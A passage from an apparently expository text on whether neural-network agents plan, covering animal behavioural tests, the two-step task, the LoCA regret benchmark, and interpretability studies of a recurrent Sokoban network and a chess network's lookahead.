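The table is feasible only because the proof uses so few goals. As stated, Theorem 1 requires competence on all goals up to depth n, and Cifuentes points out that their number grows doubly exponentially with depth. No network could store a separate answer for each. A network that succeeded at a large and varied sample, including many goals unlike those in its training, would have to work out at least some of its answers from something more compact. Planning with a transition model would be an obvious way to do that. This is a reasonable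 argument for planning, but it assumes that the network's size is limited, which the theorem does not, and it requires evidence that the agent succeeds at unfamiliar goals.

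## Behavioural tests for planning

Psychologists tested animals for planning long before anyone trained neural networks to act. They usually changed something after training and watched how quickly the animal adjusted. An animal that plans can work out at once how the change affects its choices, while one that relies on stored values has to relearn them.

In a 1930 experiment, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander for ten days through a maze with 14 choice points and no food. On the eleventh day, the researchers put food at the end. Almost at once, these rats made as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start. They had learned the layout without a reward, which psychologists call *latent learning*.

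An agent that stores only values has nothing to learn until the food appears. With one-step temporal-difference updates, information about the food then moves back by about one choice point per run, so it takes about 14 runs to reach the first choice point. A successor representation would be much faster, because the rats could have learned in the first ten days which places tend to follow which, and a single meal would then give every place in the maze a value. So simple stored values can't explain latent learning, but a successor representation can, without the animal looking ahead.

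Tolman and Honzik's detour experiment is harder to explain this way. Rats could reach food by a short, a medium or a long path, and the short and medium paths shared their last stretch. When a block closed the start of the short path, the rats usually took the medium one. The experimenters then moved the block to the shared stretch. After running into it, most rats went back and took the long path without trying the medium one. A stored successor representation would still predict that the medium path leads to food. But an agent trained in thousands of mazes with closed passages could learn which path to try after hitting a block in a given place, just as the blind navigators could have learned to cut across rooms.

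Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe another classic test, in which one reward loses its value. An animal learns to press two levers for pellets of different flavours. Experimenters then pair one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and later watch which lever the animal presses when neither delivers food. An animal that predicts what each lever produces will avoid the lever for the flavour paired with illness. Animals tend to do so after a little training, but after long training they may press both levers as before. Their ordinary lever-pressing doesn't reveal this difference, so good performance on a familiar task is weak evidence of how an animal chooses.

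A recurrent policy can pass these tests without planning. Values fixed in the network's weights take time to relearn, but a recurrent network's values can also depend on its memory. A single observation can change the memory, and therefore the action, without any relearning. This matters for the two-step task, which psychologists designed to detect planning in people.

### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave 17 people about 200 trials each. On every trial, a person first chose between two options, A and B. Option A led to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and a blue screen the other 30 percent. Option B did the reverse. Each screen offered two further options, which paid money with probabilities that drifted slowly during the experiment.

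Suppose someone chooses A, reaches the blue screen, which happens only 30% of the time after A, and wins. Simple reinforcement favours choosing A again because it led to a win. A planner should switch to B, which leads to the blue screen more often. If the win raises the estimated value of the blue screen from 0.5 to 0.6 while pink stays at 0.5, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.57.

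The test looks at how often people repeat their first choice. Reinforcement predicts more repetition after any win. Planning predicts more repetition after a win that followed a common transition or a loss that followed a rare one. Daw and colleagues found both patterns. In a model that combined the two strategies, the median weight on planning was 39 percent, with the rest on reinforcement.

Akam and colleagues showed that an agent can produce the planner's pattern without planning. They simulated a simpler version in which common transitions happen 80 percent of the time and each screen has only one option. One screen pays on 80 percent of visits and the other on 20 percent, and they swap every 50 trials. One of the simulated agents, called *reward-as-cue*, treats the result of the last trial as a signal for what to do next. It learns by model-free reinforcement which option is better after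 each of the four possible results. These are the first choices that each strategy favours after a trial in which the agent chose A:

| Result of choosing A | Reinforcement | Planning | Reward-as-cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink screen, win | A | A | A |
| Blue screen, win | A | B | B |
| Pink screen, loss | B | B | B |
| Blue screen, loss | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical. The reward-as-cue agent has learned only that choosing B tends to be rewarded after a reward on the blue screen. It never learns that B usually leads to that screen.

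This agent differs visibly from a planner because only the last trial affects its choice. Another of Akam and colleagues' agents, *latent-state*, also uses earlier trials. It keeps a belief about which screen currently gives more reward and updates it by Bayes' rule. If it starts undecided, one win on pink raises the probability that pink is the better screen from 50 to 80 percent, and a second win there raises it to about 94 percent. The agent then usually chooses A if it believes pink is better and B if it believes blue is. Over many trials, its choices look very similar to the planner's, and it gets about as much reward.

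Akam and colleagues programmed the latent-state agent's rule for choosing between A and B, but a neural network can learn similar behaviour. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the two-step task by model-free reinforcement learning and then froze its weights. The network could then adapt only through its memory, yet its choices still showed the planner's pattern. This pattern doesn't show whether the network used its memory to predict the results of A and B or to select a choice it had learned for each belief.

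This is the closest precedent for the problem of decoded beliefs. The latent-state agent uses its recent history to infer something hidden, as the wheeled robot infers friction, and maps that belief to an action. As with the two puck controllers, neither reading nor overwriting the belief would distinguish this agent from a planner. Akam and colleagues describe the latent state as "a form of world model", but note that it doesn't predict which state follows an action. They compare the agent to a commuter who once had to figure out how to get to work but now only checks whether it is rush hour and chooses a route accordingly.

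### Can a better version catch the reactive agents?

In the simplified task, even the plain reinforcement agent partly shows the planner's pattern. Its preference for A over B tends to be stronger when it has chosen correctly, and correct choices also lead more often to wins after common transitions and losses after rare ones. Akam and colleagues found that this false signal disappears if the analysis accounts for whether the previous choice was correct. The pattern can also change for a real planner. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* shows that if every option on both screens gives a reward 80 percent of the time, a planner repeats its choice less often after common transitions.

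Planning earns little extra reward in the original task. Akam and colleagues' planner won on 55.7 percent of trials and their reinforcement agent on 55.8 percent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no advantage for planning in simulations. In the simplified task, the planner won on 64.9 percent of trials and the reinforcement agent on 59.4 percent. But the changes that give planning an advantage also make it easier to learn a shortcut like reward-as-cue.

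Akam and colleagues distinguished the latent-state agent from the planner by fitting models to the agents' choices, but they used 100,000 simulated trials per agent. They also suggested occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts to lead mostly to blue. An agent then can't tell from a win on pink alone which option to choose next. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment that used such reversals for this reason.

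A policy based only on which screen gives more reward fails when the transitions reverse. However, a recurrent network trained on many reversals could keep two beliefs, one about which screen is better and one about the current transitions. It would then need only four rules, such as "choose B if pink is better and the transitions are reversed". The transition probabilities would be decodable from the network's memory, so it would have at least part of a transition model. But it could still choose by rule, without using the probabilities to calculate the value of each option.

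Akam and colleagues doubt that most people in these experiments used such strategies. The participants did only about 200 trials, and which screen is better has to change many times before someone can discover that wins on pink predict success with A. The experimenters had also explained how the task worked. Neither reason applies to a robot controller that has practised on thousands of simulated floors.

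### A local change in reward

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted the idea of changing a reward into a test for artificial agents. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The agent's world has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. At first T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, so from most places it is best to head for T1. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains on this task until what it has learned stops changing.
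2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent starts every attempt close to T1, beyond a one-way passage, so it can discover the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the world.
3. The agent can explore the whole world again. The researchers regularly pause training and test whether it goes to T2 from somewhere in the middle.

An agent with an accurate model and a good planning method should go to T2 as soon as the third phase begins. The *LoCA regret* measures how far an agent falls short of this:

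regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ.

Here fᵢ is the fraction of attempts that reach T2 in the i-th test, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that always goes to T2 has zero regret.

In a small grid world, an agent that learned a model and recalculated all its values at every step had zero regret, even when it learned the model slowly. A model-free agent trained with Sarsa, a temporal-difference method, had a regret of about 14,900. Van Seijen and colleagues also tested agents with models that predict one or more steps ahead. Their regret was about 1,700 for one step, 24,900 for two and 34,800 for five. Only the multi-step predictions assume that the agent behaves as usual. Those models had learned where the agent would end up if it kept heading for T1, so they were little help in deciding to go elsewhere. Accurate on-policy predictions can therefore make an agent slower to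 adapt.

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. So even an agent that plans by tree search did not adapt immediately.

Later work found similar failures in other model-based agents. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) turned LoCA into a pass-or-fail test, which PlaNet and DreamerV2 both failed on a simulated two-jointed arm. These agents train their models on a store of past experience. DreamerV2 went on overestimating the reward at T1 if the researchers kept the old experience. When they replaced it with a small amount of random experience before the second phase, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere.

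The failures were fixable. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, deleted only the old experience that was close to new experience, and both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted much better. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave agents separate models for different parts of the world, so that an agent could update one without disturbing the rest. This also enabled PlaNet and Dreamer to adapt. The simplest version divides the world by the rewards found there, which suits LoCA particularly well.

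An agent that fails LoCA may still be planning, but with an out-of-date model. Passing LoCA also doesn't show that an agent plans at the moment it chooses an action. Alver and colleagues note that PlaNet plans at decision time, while Dreamer plans in the background, using its model for training.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues say that adapting this well is "impossible to achieve without an internal world model". That is plausible for an agent trained only in one world where T1 gives a reward of 4, but much less plausible for a recurrent policy trained in many worlds with different rewards. If its memory persists between attempts, such a policy could just store the last reward it got from T1 and go to T2 whenever that reward was less than 2.

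### Extra time to compute

A planner should also choose better with more time to compute. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tested this on Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. They trained a recurrent network called DRC by model-free reinforcement learning. For each move, it several times updates its memory, which has the same two-dimensional layout as the board.

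Guez and colleagues deliberately define planning by behaviour. They question whether we should say that a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly is not planning. The difference between planning and imitating a planner may not matter for predicting what the network will do on familiar levels. It matters more on unfamiliar levels, where the imitation may break down.

Guez and colleagues look for three signs of planning: good performance in new situations, efficient learning and improvement with extra computation. DRC solved 99 percent of new Sokoban levels of the standard difficulty, compared with 84 percent for I2A, an agent built to simulate future events. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5 percent, while I2A's fell by 34 percent in an earlier result they cite. However, a large network without memory solved 96 percent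 of the standard levels. These scores show that DRC learned something general about the game, but they don't show that it compares possible futures.

For the third sign, Guez and colleagues kept the agent still at the start of a level while its network continued to process the same image. Up to ten of these extra steps increased the share of medium-difficulty levels the agent solved by about 5 percent. Two later papers give the gain as 4.7 percent but differ on the number of extra steps. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports six, while *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports ten.

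The image shows the whole board and doesn't change, so the agent can't be gathering new evidence about the level and must be benefiting from further computation. This is an advantage over most tests on robots, where a recurrent controller may improve only because its estimate of the friction gets better.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the agent also creates such pauses for itself. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Most of these detours begin in the first five steps of a level. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of these early detours. When the researchers replaced a detour with an equally long wait, the agent followed the same path as it had after the detour for at least 30 steps in 60 percent or more of the levels.

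They also trained versions of the agent with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in circles. This makes it unlikely that most of the circles are just clumsy navigation. Training seems to have favoured delay because the benefit of extra computation outweighs the penalty for the extra steps.

### Is the extra computation a search?

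The extra steps may help only because the network starts each level with an empty memory, and its first few updates may not be enough to reach a state from which it acts well. One could test the simplest version of this explanation by showing the network an empty board during the extra steps. If it still improved, the benefit would come from the additional memory updates rather than from any computation about the level.

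The network may also need time to recognise features of the position. A box in a corner is permanently stuck, and a box beside a wall may be stuck too, depending on where the targets are. A reactive policy could detect these features gradually, then choose a push that usually works. It would improve with time because recognition takes several updates, even if it never compared possible sequences of moves.

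Guez and colleagues found that repeating the input gave no similar gain in a recurrent network whose memory lacks the layout of the board. But networks of this type also played much worse. Even a larger one solved only 74 percent of the standard levels, so the tested network may not have learned a computation that more time could improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that extra time helps more on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the agent solved only when given six extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time may have let the agent consider later boxes, or the network may have needed it to recognise how a distant box limits the first push.

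They also found no correlation between the benefit of extra time and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine on each level. This is evidence against a search resembling A*, but a network could search in a different order or rule out bad moves by different rules. The gain also levels off, and performance declines slightly beyond 16 steps. Unlike an ideal search, a learned one might get worse with more time, because training never required it to run for so long.

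The boundary between recognition and planning is also blurry. Suppose a network marks each target, then the squares from which a box could reach it in one push, then in two, and so on. This is similar to dynamic programming, a standard planning method, although the network never tries out complete routes one by one. More time would help this network just as it would help a search, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell the two computations apart. Bush and colleagues did so because, they note, mechanisms other than planning could also produce the agent's behaviour.

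### What the tests rule out

Each test makes some reactive explanations less plausible but leaves others:

| Result | What it counts against | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Quick adjustment to a new reward | Values fixed in the weights | A successor representation, or an action learned for each remembered reward |
| An immediate detour | An unchanged successor representation | A response learned from similar blocks |
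| The two-step pattern | Repeating whatever led to a win | An action learned for each belief about the rewards |
| The same pattern with reversing transitions | Using beliefs about rewards alone | An action learned for each combination of beliefs |
| A pass on LoCA | Learning values only from direct experience in one world | A policy trained with a model, or a remembered reward |
| Better choices after repeated identical input | A computation that is complete after one step | A memory that settles, or slow recognition |

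The first five tests, like the one with the puck on the two-part surface, depend on the agent meeting something new. Domain randomization is meant to leave as little as possible new to the agent, so a pass is weaker evidence of planning when training is more varied.

Suppose a planner has a 90 percent chance of passing some test. If a reactive agent with narrow training has a 5 percent chance, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of planning by 18. If varied training raises the reactive agent's chance to 60 percent, the same pass multiplies them by only 1.5. (These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.)

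Variety among levels weakens the thinking-time test for a different reason. An agent that must handle many kinds of level has more to recognise before it can act well, so even a reactive agent would benefit from extra updates. Training on many levels where an early push is fatal can also teach an agent to delay, whether it uses the time for search or for recognition.

Variety may also make planning more likely, for the reasons Hubinger and colleagues give. An agent trained on a million different mazes may well be a better candidate for planning than one trained on ten, but one more success in a familiar kind of maze would add little evidence that an agent plans.

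## A Sokoban agent whose internal plans have been traced

DRC, a network that plays Sokoban, solves more levels when it has extra time to compute, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it uses that time to plan or to recognise features of the position. To find out, two research groups have examined the internals of trained copies of the network. Their combined work is the fullest account so far of planning in a model-free agent.

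### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is an 8 by 8 board with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves one square at a time. If it steps into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull boxes. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 points for getting all four onto targets, and it gets a small penalty for every step.

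Each of DRC's three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. A layer updates every square with the same weights, and a square's new numbers depend mostly on the old numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. Another connection sends a summary of the whole board to every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues trained their copy by model-free reinforcement learning for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels. It solved 97.3 percent of levels it had not been trained on.

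### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store a plan as a map, with a note at each square about what will happen there. They therefore trained linear probes to predict two things about every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

The answer to each question is one of the four directions or "never". The researchers could determine the correct answers only after watching the agent finish the level. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square in question.

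They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. In the second layer, the scores for the four directions were between 0.91 and 0.93 for box pushes and between 0.81 and 0.83 for the agent's own steps. They also trained baseline probes of the same kind on the raw input for the square. These scored 0 for three of the directions. For the fourth, they scored 0.31 for box pushes and 0.23 for the agent's steps. When the probes also received the eight neighbouring squares, the baseline for box pushes rose to about 0.4, compared with about 0.93 for probes on the network's memory.

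A linear probe that takes in only a small patch of the board can't compute a route across it, so the network must have done most of that computation. But the probe's predictions are still on-policy, like those for the patrol robot, so they don't show that the agent compared possible futures.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained a linear probe on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. It did only slightly better than a probe on the raw input, so the network does not seem to store such a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

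The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually join into routes from boxes to targets. These routes often grow over the first few passes through the network, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, until they meet. This resembles *bidirectional search*, a standard method that works from the start and the goal at the same time. Several routes can grow at once.

Some routes also change before the agent acts on them. In one level, the arrows first ran from a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing the box there would have sealed the corridor and left another box and target out of reach behind it. A few passes later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the routes for two boxes first ended at the same target, and then one of the routes changed to end at a free target.

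These examples look like evaluation, but the researchers designed the levels to make changes of route visible and chose the examples to illustrate them. The examples don't show how often the network replaces a bad route or a good one.

### What the extra time is for

Bush and colleagues measured more systematically how the plans improve over time. They held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra passes, and decoded the arrows after each pass. The arrows increasingly matched what the agent later did.

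A memory that was merely settling into a stable state could produce the same improvement. The researchers therefore built levels with a corridor that has a box and a target at its far end. Another target is at the entrance, with a box right beside it and the agent next to that box. Pushing this box onto the target earns an immediate point but blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable.

The agent needed more time when the corridor was longer. It solved at least half of the levels with no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, with two extra steps at 10 squares, and with three at 14. During this time, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the plan for the nearby box changed, and the agent pushed that box aside instead. If the extra steps only gave the memory time to settle after starting out empty, there would be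 no obvious reason for the corridor's length to matter.

The plans can also respond to changes during a level. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to another route. A stored successor representation would keep predicting the old route, as with the closed fire door. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three of the five published examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

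### Forcing the agent to take the long way

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the arrows by changing them. A linear probe has 32 weights for each answer it can give, and adding them to the memory at a square makes the memory look more like that answer.

They created 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Normally it took the shorter option. The researchers wrote "never" on the squares of the short route and one arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random lists of numbers of similar size:

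| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random numbers | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random numbers worked surprisingly often, and their success at changing the agent's path varied between sets with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. Disturbing the short route is apparently sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The evidence from box routes in the first layer is therefore fairly weak, but the results in the third layer are hard to explain unless the agent uses the arrows.

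The researchers wrote only the first arrow of the long route. In their examples, the network then extended the decoded plan along the rest of the route. This suggests they had changed a plan and not just a single move.

Another intervention provides better evidence of evaluation. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels similar to the ones with corridors. The agent solved none of them without extra time, because it always pushed the nearby box into the entrance. The researchers then wrote a single arrow at the entrance, representing that the agent would later step into the corridor. The arrow represents nothing about the box, yet it enabled the agent to solve levels it otherwise failed, which requires pushing the box out of the way. Some part of the network must therefore register that a box in the entrance blocks the agent's way.

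This worked very well in the second layer. Writing a new direction for the box itself worked no better there than writing random numbers, but it worked much better in the third layer. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans either in the second layer or on the way to the third.

The researchers also probed copies of the network saved every million training steps for the first 50 million. The more accurately probes could read the arrows from a copy, the more additional levels it solved when given five extra steps. Many abilities improve together during training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions. But if the network had benefited from extra time long before it had any decodable plans, that would have counted against the planning explanation.

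### How the weights build and prune a route

In *Interpreting learned search* (which has also appeared as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined how the network constructs these routes. They studied a DRC trained for 2 billion steps on 10 by 10 boards, whose outer squares are always walls.

The 32 numbers per square form 32 grids the size of the board, called *channels*. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and the researchers inspected every one. They classified 59 as *path channels*, which store future moves. A "box right" channel, for example, has high values on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others, the long-term channels, cover steps 10 to 50. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the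 second move until the agent has made the first.

To test whether the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the information these channels had built up over earlier steps, replacing it with what the network would have computed from the previous image alone, starting with an empty memory. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

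The researchers then traced the weights that connect the channels. They found four main mechanisms:

1. **Starting.** Some weights start a path at each box and another at each target.
2. **Extending.** If the "box right" channel is active at a square, other weights activate it at the next square to the right. Similar weights extend paths backwards from targets. Weaker ones make a path turn, so paths usually turn only when they can't continue straight ahead.
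3. **Stopping and pruning.** Walls add negative values to the path channels. The weights that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, which erases routes that lead nowhere.
4. **Choosing.** When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning mechanism on 512 levels. They looked for moments when an arrow lost more than half its strength right after a neighbouring square turned negative, and changed the negative value to positive. The arrow then kept its strength in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels, but in 48.9 percent in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the fact that negative values also serve other purposes in short-term channels, such as choosing between directions.

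To test how the agent chooses between directions, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

### One small board by hand

A small board makes it easier to see how these mechanisms work together. The agent is at B1 and the box at B2, and everything outside the board is wall:

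| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | wall | floor | floor | wall | wall |
| **B** | agent | box | floor | floor | floor |
| **C** | wall | wall | floor | wall | wall |
| **D** | wall | wall | floor | wall | wall |
| **E** | wall | wall | target | wall | wall |

The solution is to push the box right once, walk round through A2 to A3, and push the box down three times. If the agent pushes the box right twice, the box ends up in a dead end at B4. The agent can't get past the box to push it back, so the level is lost.

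Suppose that a path grows by one square per round, that it goes straight ahead whenever it can, and that an arrow already on a square suppresses a later one. A path that hits a wall loses one arrow per round, starting from the wall:

| Round | "Push right" on | "Push down" on | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B2 | D3 | A path starts at the box and another at the target |
| 1 | B2, B3 | D3, C3 | Both paths grow by one square |
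| 2 | B2, B3, B4 | D3, C3 | "Push down" reaches B3, where "push right" suppresses it |
| 3 | B2, B3, B4, B5 | D3, C3 | The path from the box reaches the wall |
| 4 | B2, B3, B4 | D3, C3 | The wall's negative signal erases the arrow on B5 |
| 5 | B2, B3 | D3, C3 | The signal erases the arrow on B4 |
| 6 | B2 | D3, C3, B3 | "Push right" disappears from B3, and "push down" replaces it |

The two paths now form a single route that goes right from B2, then down from B3, C3 and D3. The pruning stops at B2 because the arrow there now leads to the target. In the real network, arrows have strengths that rise and fall gradually, and the negative signal weakens a path instead of deleting it one arrow at a time.

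The real network did something similar on a 20 by 20 level. A path growing backwards from the target went straight at a junction, turned at a wall and then hit another wall. Negative values spread back along the path, and one in the other direction replaced it at the junction. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values near the last wall positive, the network kept the bad path and planned a route through the wall.

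A reactive network could also learn not to push boxes into dead ends, and it would make the same first move on the small board. But there would be no reason for it to represent the route into the dead end and then erase it.

### Solving a board sixteen times larger

The same weights apply to every square, so most of the network can run on a board of any size. Only the final layers, which choose the move, require a 10-by-10 board. For larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a simple probe that reads the next move from the network's memory.

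The network could solve the 20 by 20 level described above, but it failed on a 40 by 40 version. The researchers could see that it failed because the arrows became fainter as the paths grew, and the paths died out after 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, the arrows stayed strong for longer, and the network solved the 40 by 40 level without further training. The change also let it solve zigzag mazes up to 25 by 25, whereas the original network had failed on all those larger than 15 by 15.

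If an arrow passed on 80 percent of its strength to the next square (an invented figure), about 4 percent would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the fraction passed on to 96 percent, leaving 54 percent after 15 squares. With a factor of 1.4, each arrow would be 12 percent stronger than the last, and bad paths would no longer fade, although the real network limits how strong an arrow can get. When the researchers tried a factor of 1.4 on the 40 by 40 level, the plan did get stuck in a loop, and the values elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

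This result is strong evidence against the idea that the network has only memorised what to do in familiar positions. It had never been run on a board this size, and the researchers chose the remedy because they understood how the network builds its routes. On even larger boards, the modified network's arrows also faded.

### Does it meet the three conditions for planning?

There is strong evidence that DRC forms plans and acts on them, two of the conditions set by Bush and colleagues. Researchers can decode the agent's planned routes, observe them growing, and change its behaviour by altering them.

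The evidence that DRC evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues mostly give examples of bad routes that disappear, along with the intervention at the corridor entrance. Taufeeque and colleagues found and tested a mechanism that makes routes disappear, but it evaluates routes in a limited way. A route survives if it connects a box to a target before a competing route does, and the network doesn't seem to compare the total reward each would bring.

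Taufeeque and colleagues showed that the network normally finds short routes because they are complete sooner, not because it counts the steps. They used two routes from a box to a target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, and started the network with both already drawn except for the last two squares. The network chose the longer route because that route reached the target with a stronger signal. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

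They conclude that DRC is a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. They add that the values in the path channels differ from the training reward, which penalizes every step, although the difference is harmless here. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, and it is debatable whether DRC does. The nearest thing it has to an objective is that paths tend to grow from targets and survive if they reach a box, and this tendency is spread over many weights.

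Taufeeque and colleagues also describe the weights that extend paths as a transition model. These weights do contain a central rule of the game, that a box pushed right moves to the next square unless a wall is in the way. However, the network works on each box separately and has no single representation of what the whole board would look like after several pushes. The weights contain only part of the transition function that Richens and colleagues describe, though planning may not require all of it.

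Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the network's 96 channels. They also don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes makes the network choose a different plan.

The network's design also makes planning unusually easy to learn. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it processes each square together with its neighbours. In Sokoban, what happens at a square depends only on the squares nearby. The network therefore only has to learn how to extend a path by one square, and the design repeats this step everywhere. The wheeled robot's controller has a single list of numbers as its memory, which doesn't match the layout of the room. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that their square-by-square probing method is unlikely to work on agents like this.

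Sokoban is also fully visible and has no chance events, so the agent has no hidden friction or mass to estimate. The case shows that model-free training can produce planning, but it provides no evidence that agents plan using their stored beliefs about hidden parameters.

### Other networks, another game and a 2026 follow-up

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies of DRC from different random starting weights. All four developed path channels and weights that extend paths, and most showed the same competition between directions. In the main network, this competition had appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

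Bush and colleagues repeated their main experiments on three networks with other designs:

| Network | Unseen levels solved | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, nine passes per move | 84.9% | Same arrows, but only 0.8% more medium-difficulty levels solved with extra time |
| Nine layers, one pass per move | 94.2% | Arrows clear only in the later layers, and 5.3% more medium-difficulty levels solved with extra time |
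| ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory | Not reported | Arrows improve from block to block, then become harder to read |

The ResNet result suggests that a network can refine a plan within a single pass, without any memory. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They show the ResNet's plan for four levels, and in two of them the network had not found a successful route by the tenth block.

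These experiments are another example of the gap between what probes can decode and what the network uses. In the nine-layer network, probes read box routes somewhat more accurately from the eighth layer than from the sixth, but changing the routes worked much better in the sixth. In the ResNet, interventions worked very well in the first block, although the arrows were easier to read later in the network. So the layer where a plan is easiest to decode may hold only a copy of it.

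Evidence from other games is scarce. Bush and colleagues report early signs of planning in Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. These results come from probes, without interventions, and Mini PacMan is played on a grid, like Sokoban. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether and how it plans. The agents had no internet access and did not receive the original paper, which Chung had co-written. Over three attempts, they recovered an average of 8.33 of that paper's 11 main findings. They were better at finding representations of future moves than at explaining how plans develop or changing them through interventions, and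 they missed that the network plans from both ends.

This modestly supports the original findings, because the question already suggested what to look for and the score measures agreement with the paper rather than whether the paper is right. The paper might also have been in the underlying language models' training data, but other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6 to 19 percent of the findings, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain the result.

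## Lookahead in chess networks and language models

The Sokoban agent learned to plan by trial and error, whereas the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, learned by imitating a planner. The engine combines this network with a tree search. The network suggests promising moves, the search explores where they lead, and training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search explored most. Without the search, the network still plays well enough for a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It might do this by looking ahead internally, or by recognising the kinds of position in which the search favoured a certain move during training.

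### A chess network without its search

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) was the first to report that the network represents its future moves and uses them to choose its current one. In one of the paper's puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move while it is choosing the knight move, and that information should affect its choice.

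The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It treats the 64 squares like the words of a text. Each square has its own activations, and components called attention heads carry information from one square to another. The final score of a move depends only on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, so Jenner and colleagues looked for information about future moves in the activations of the squares where those moves would land.

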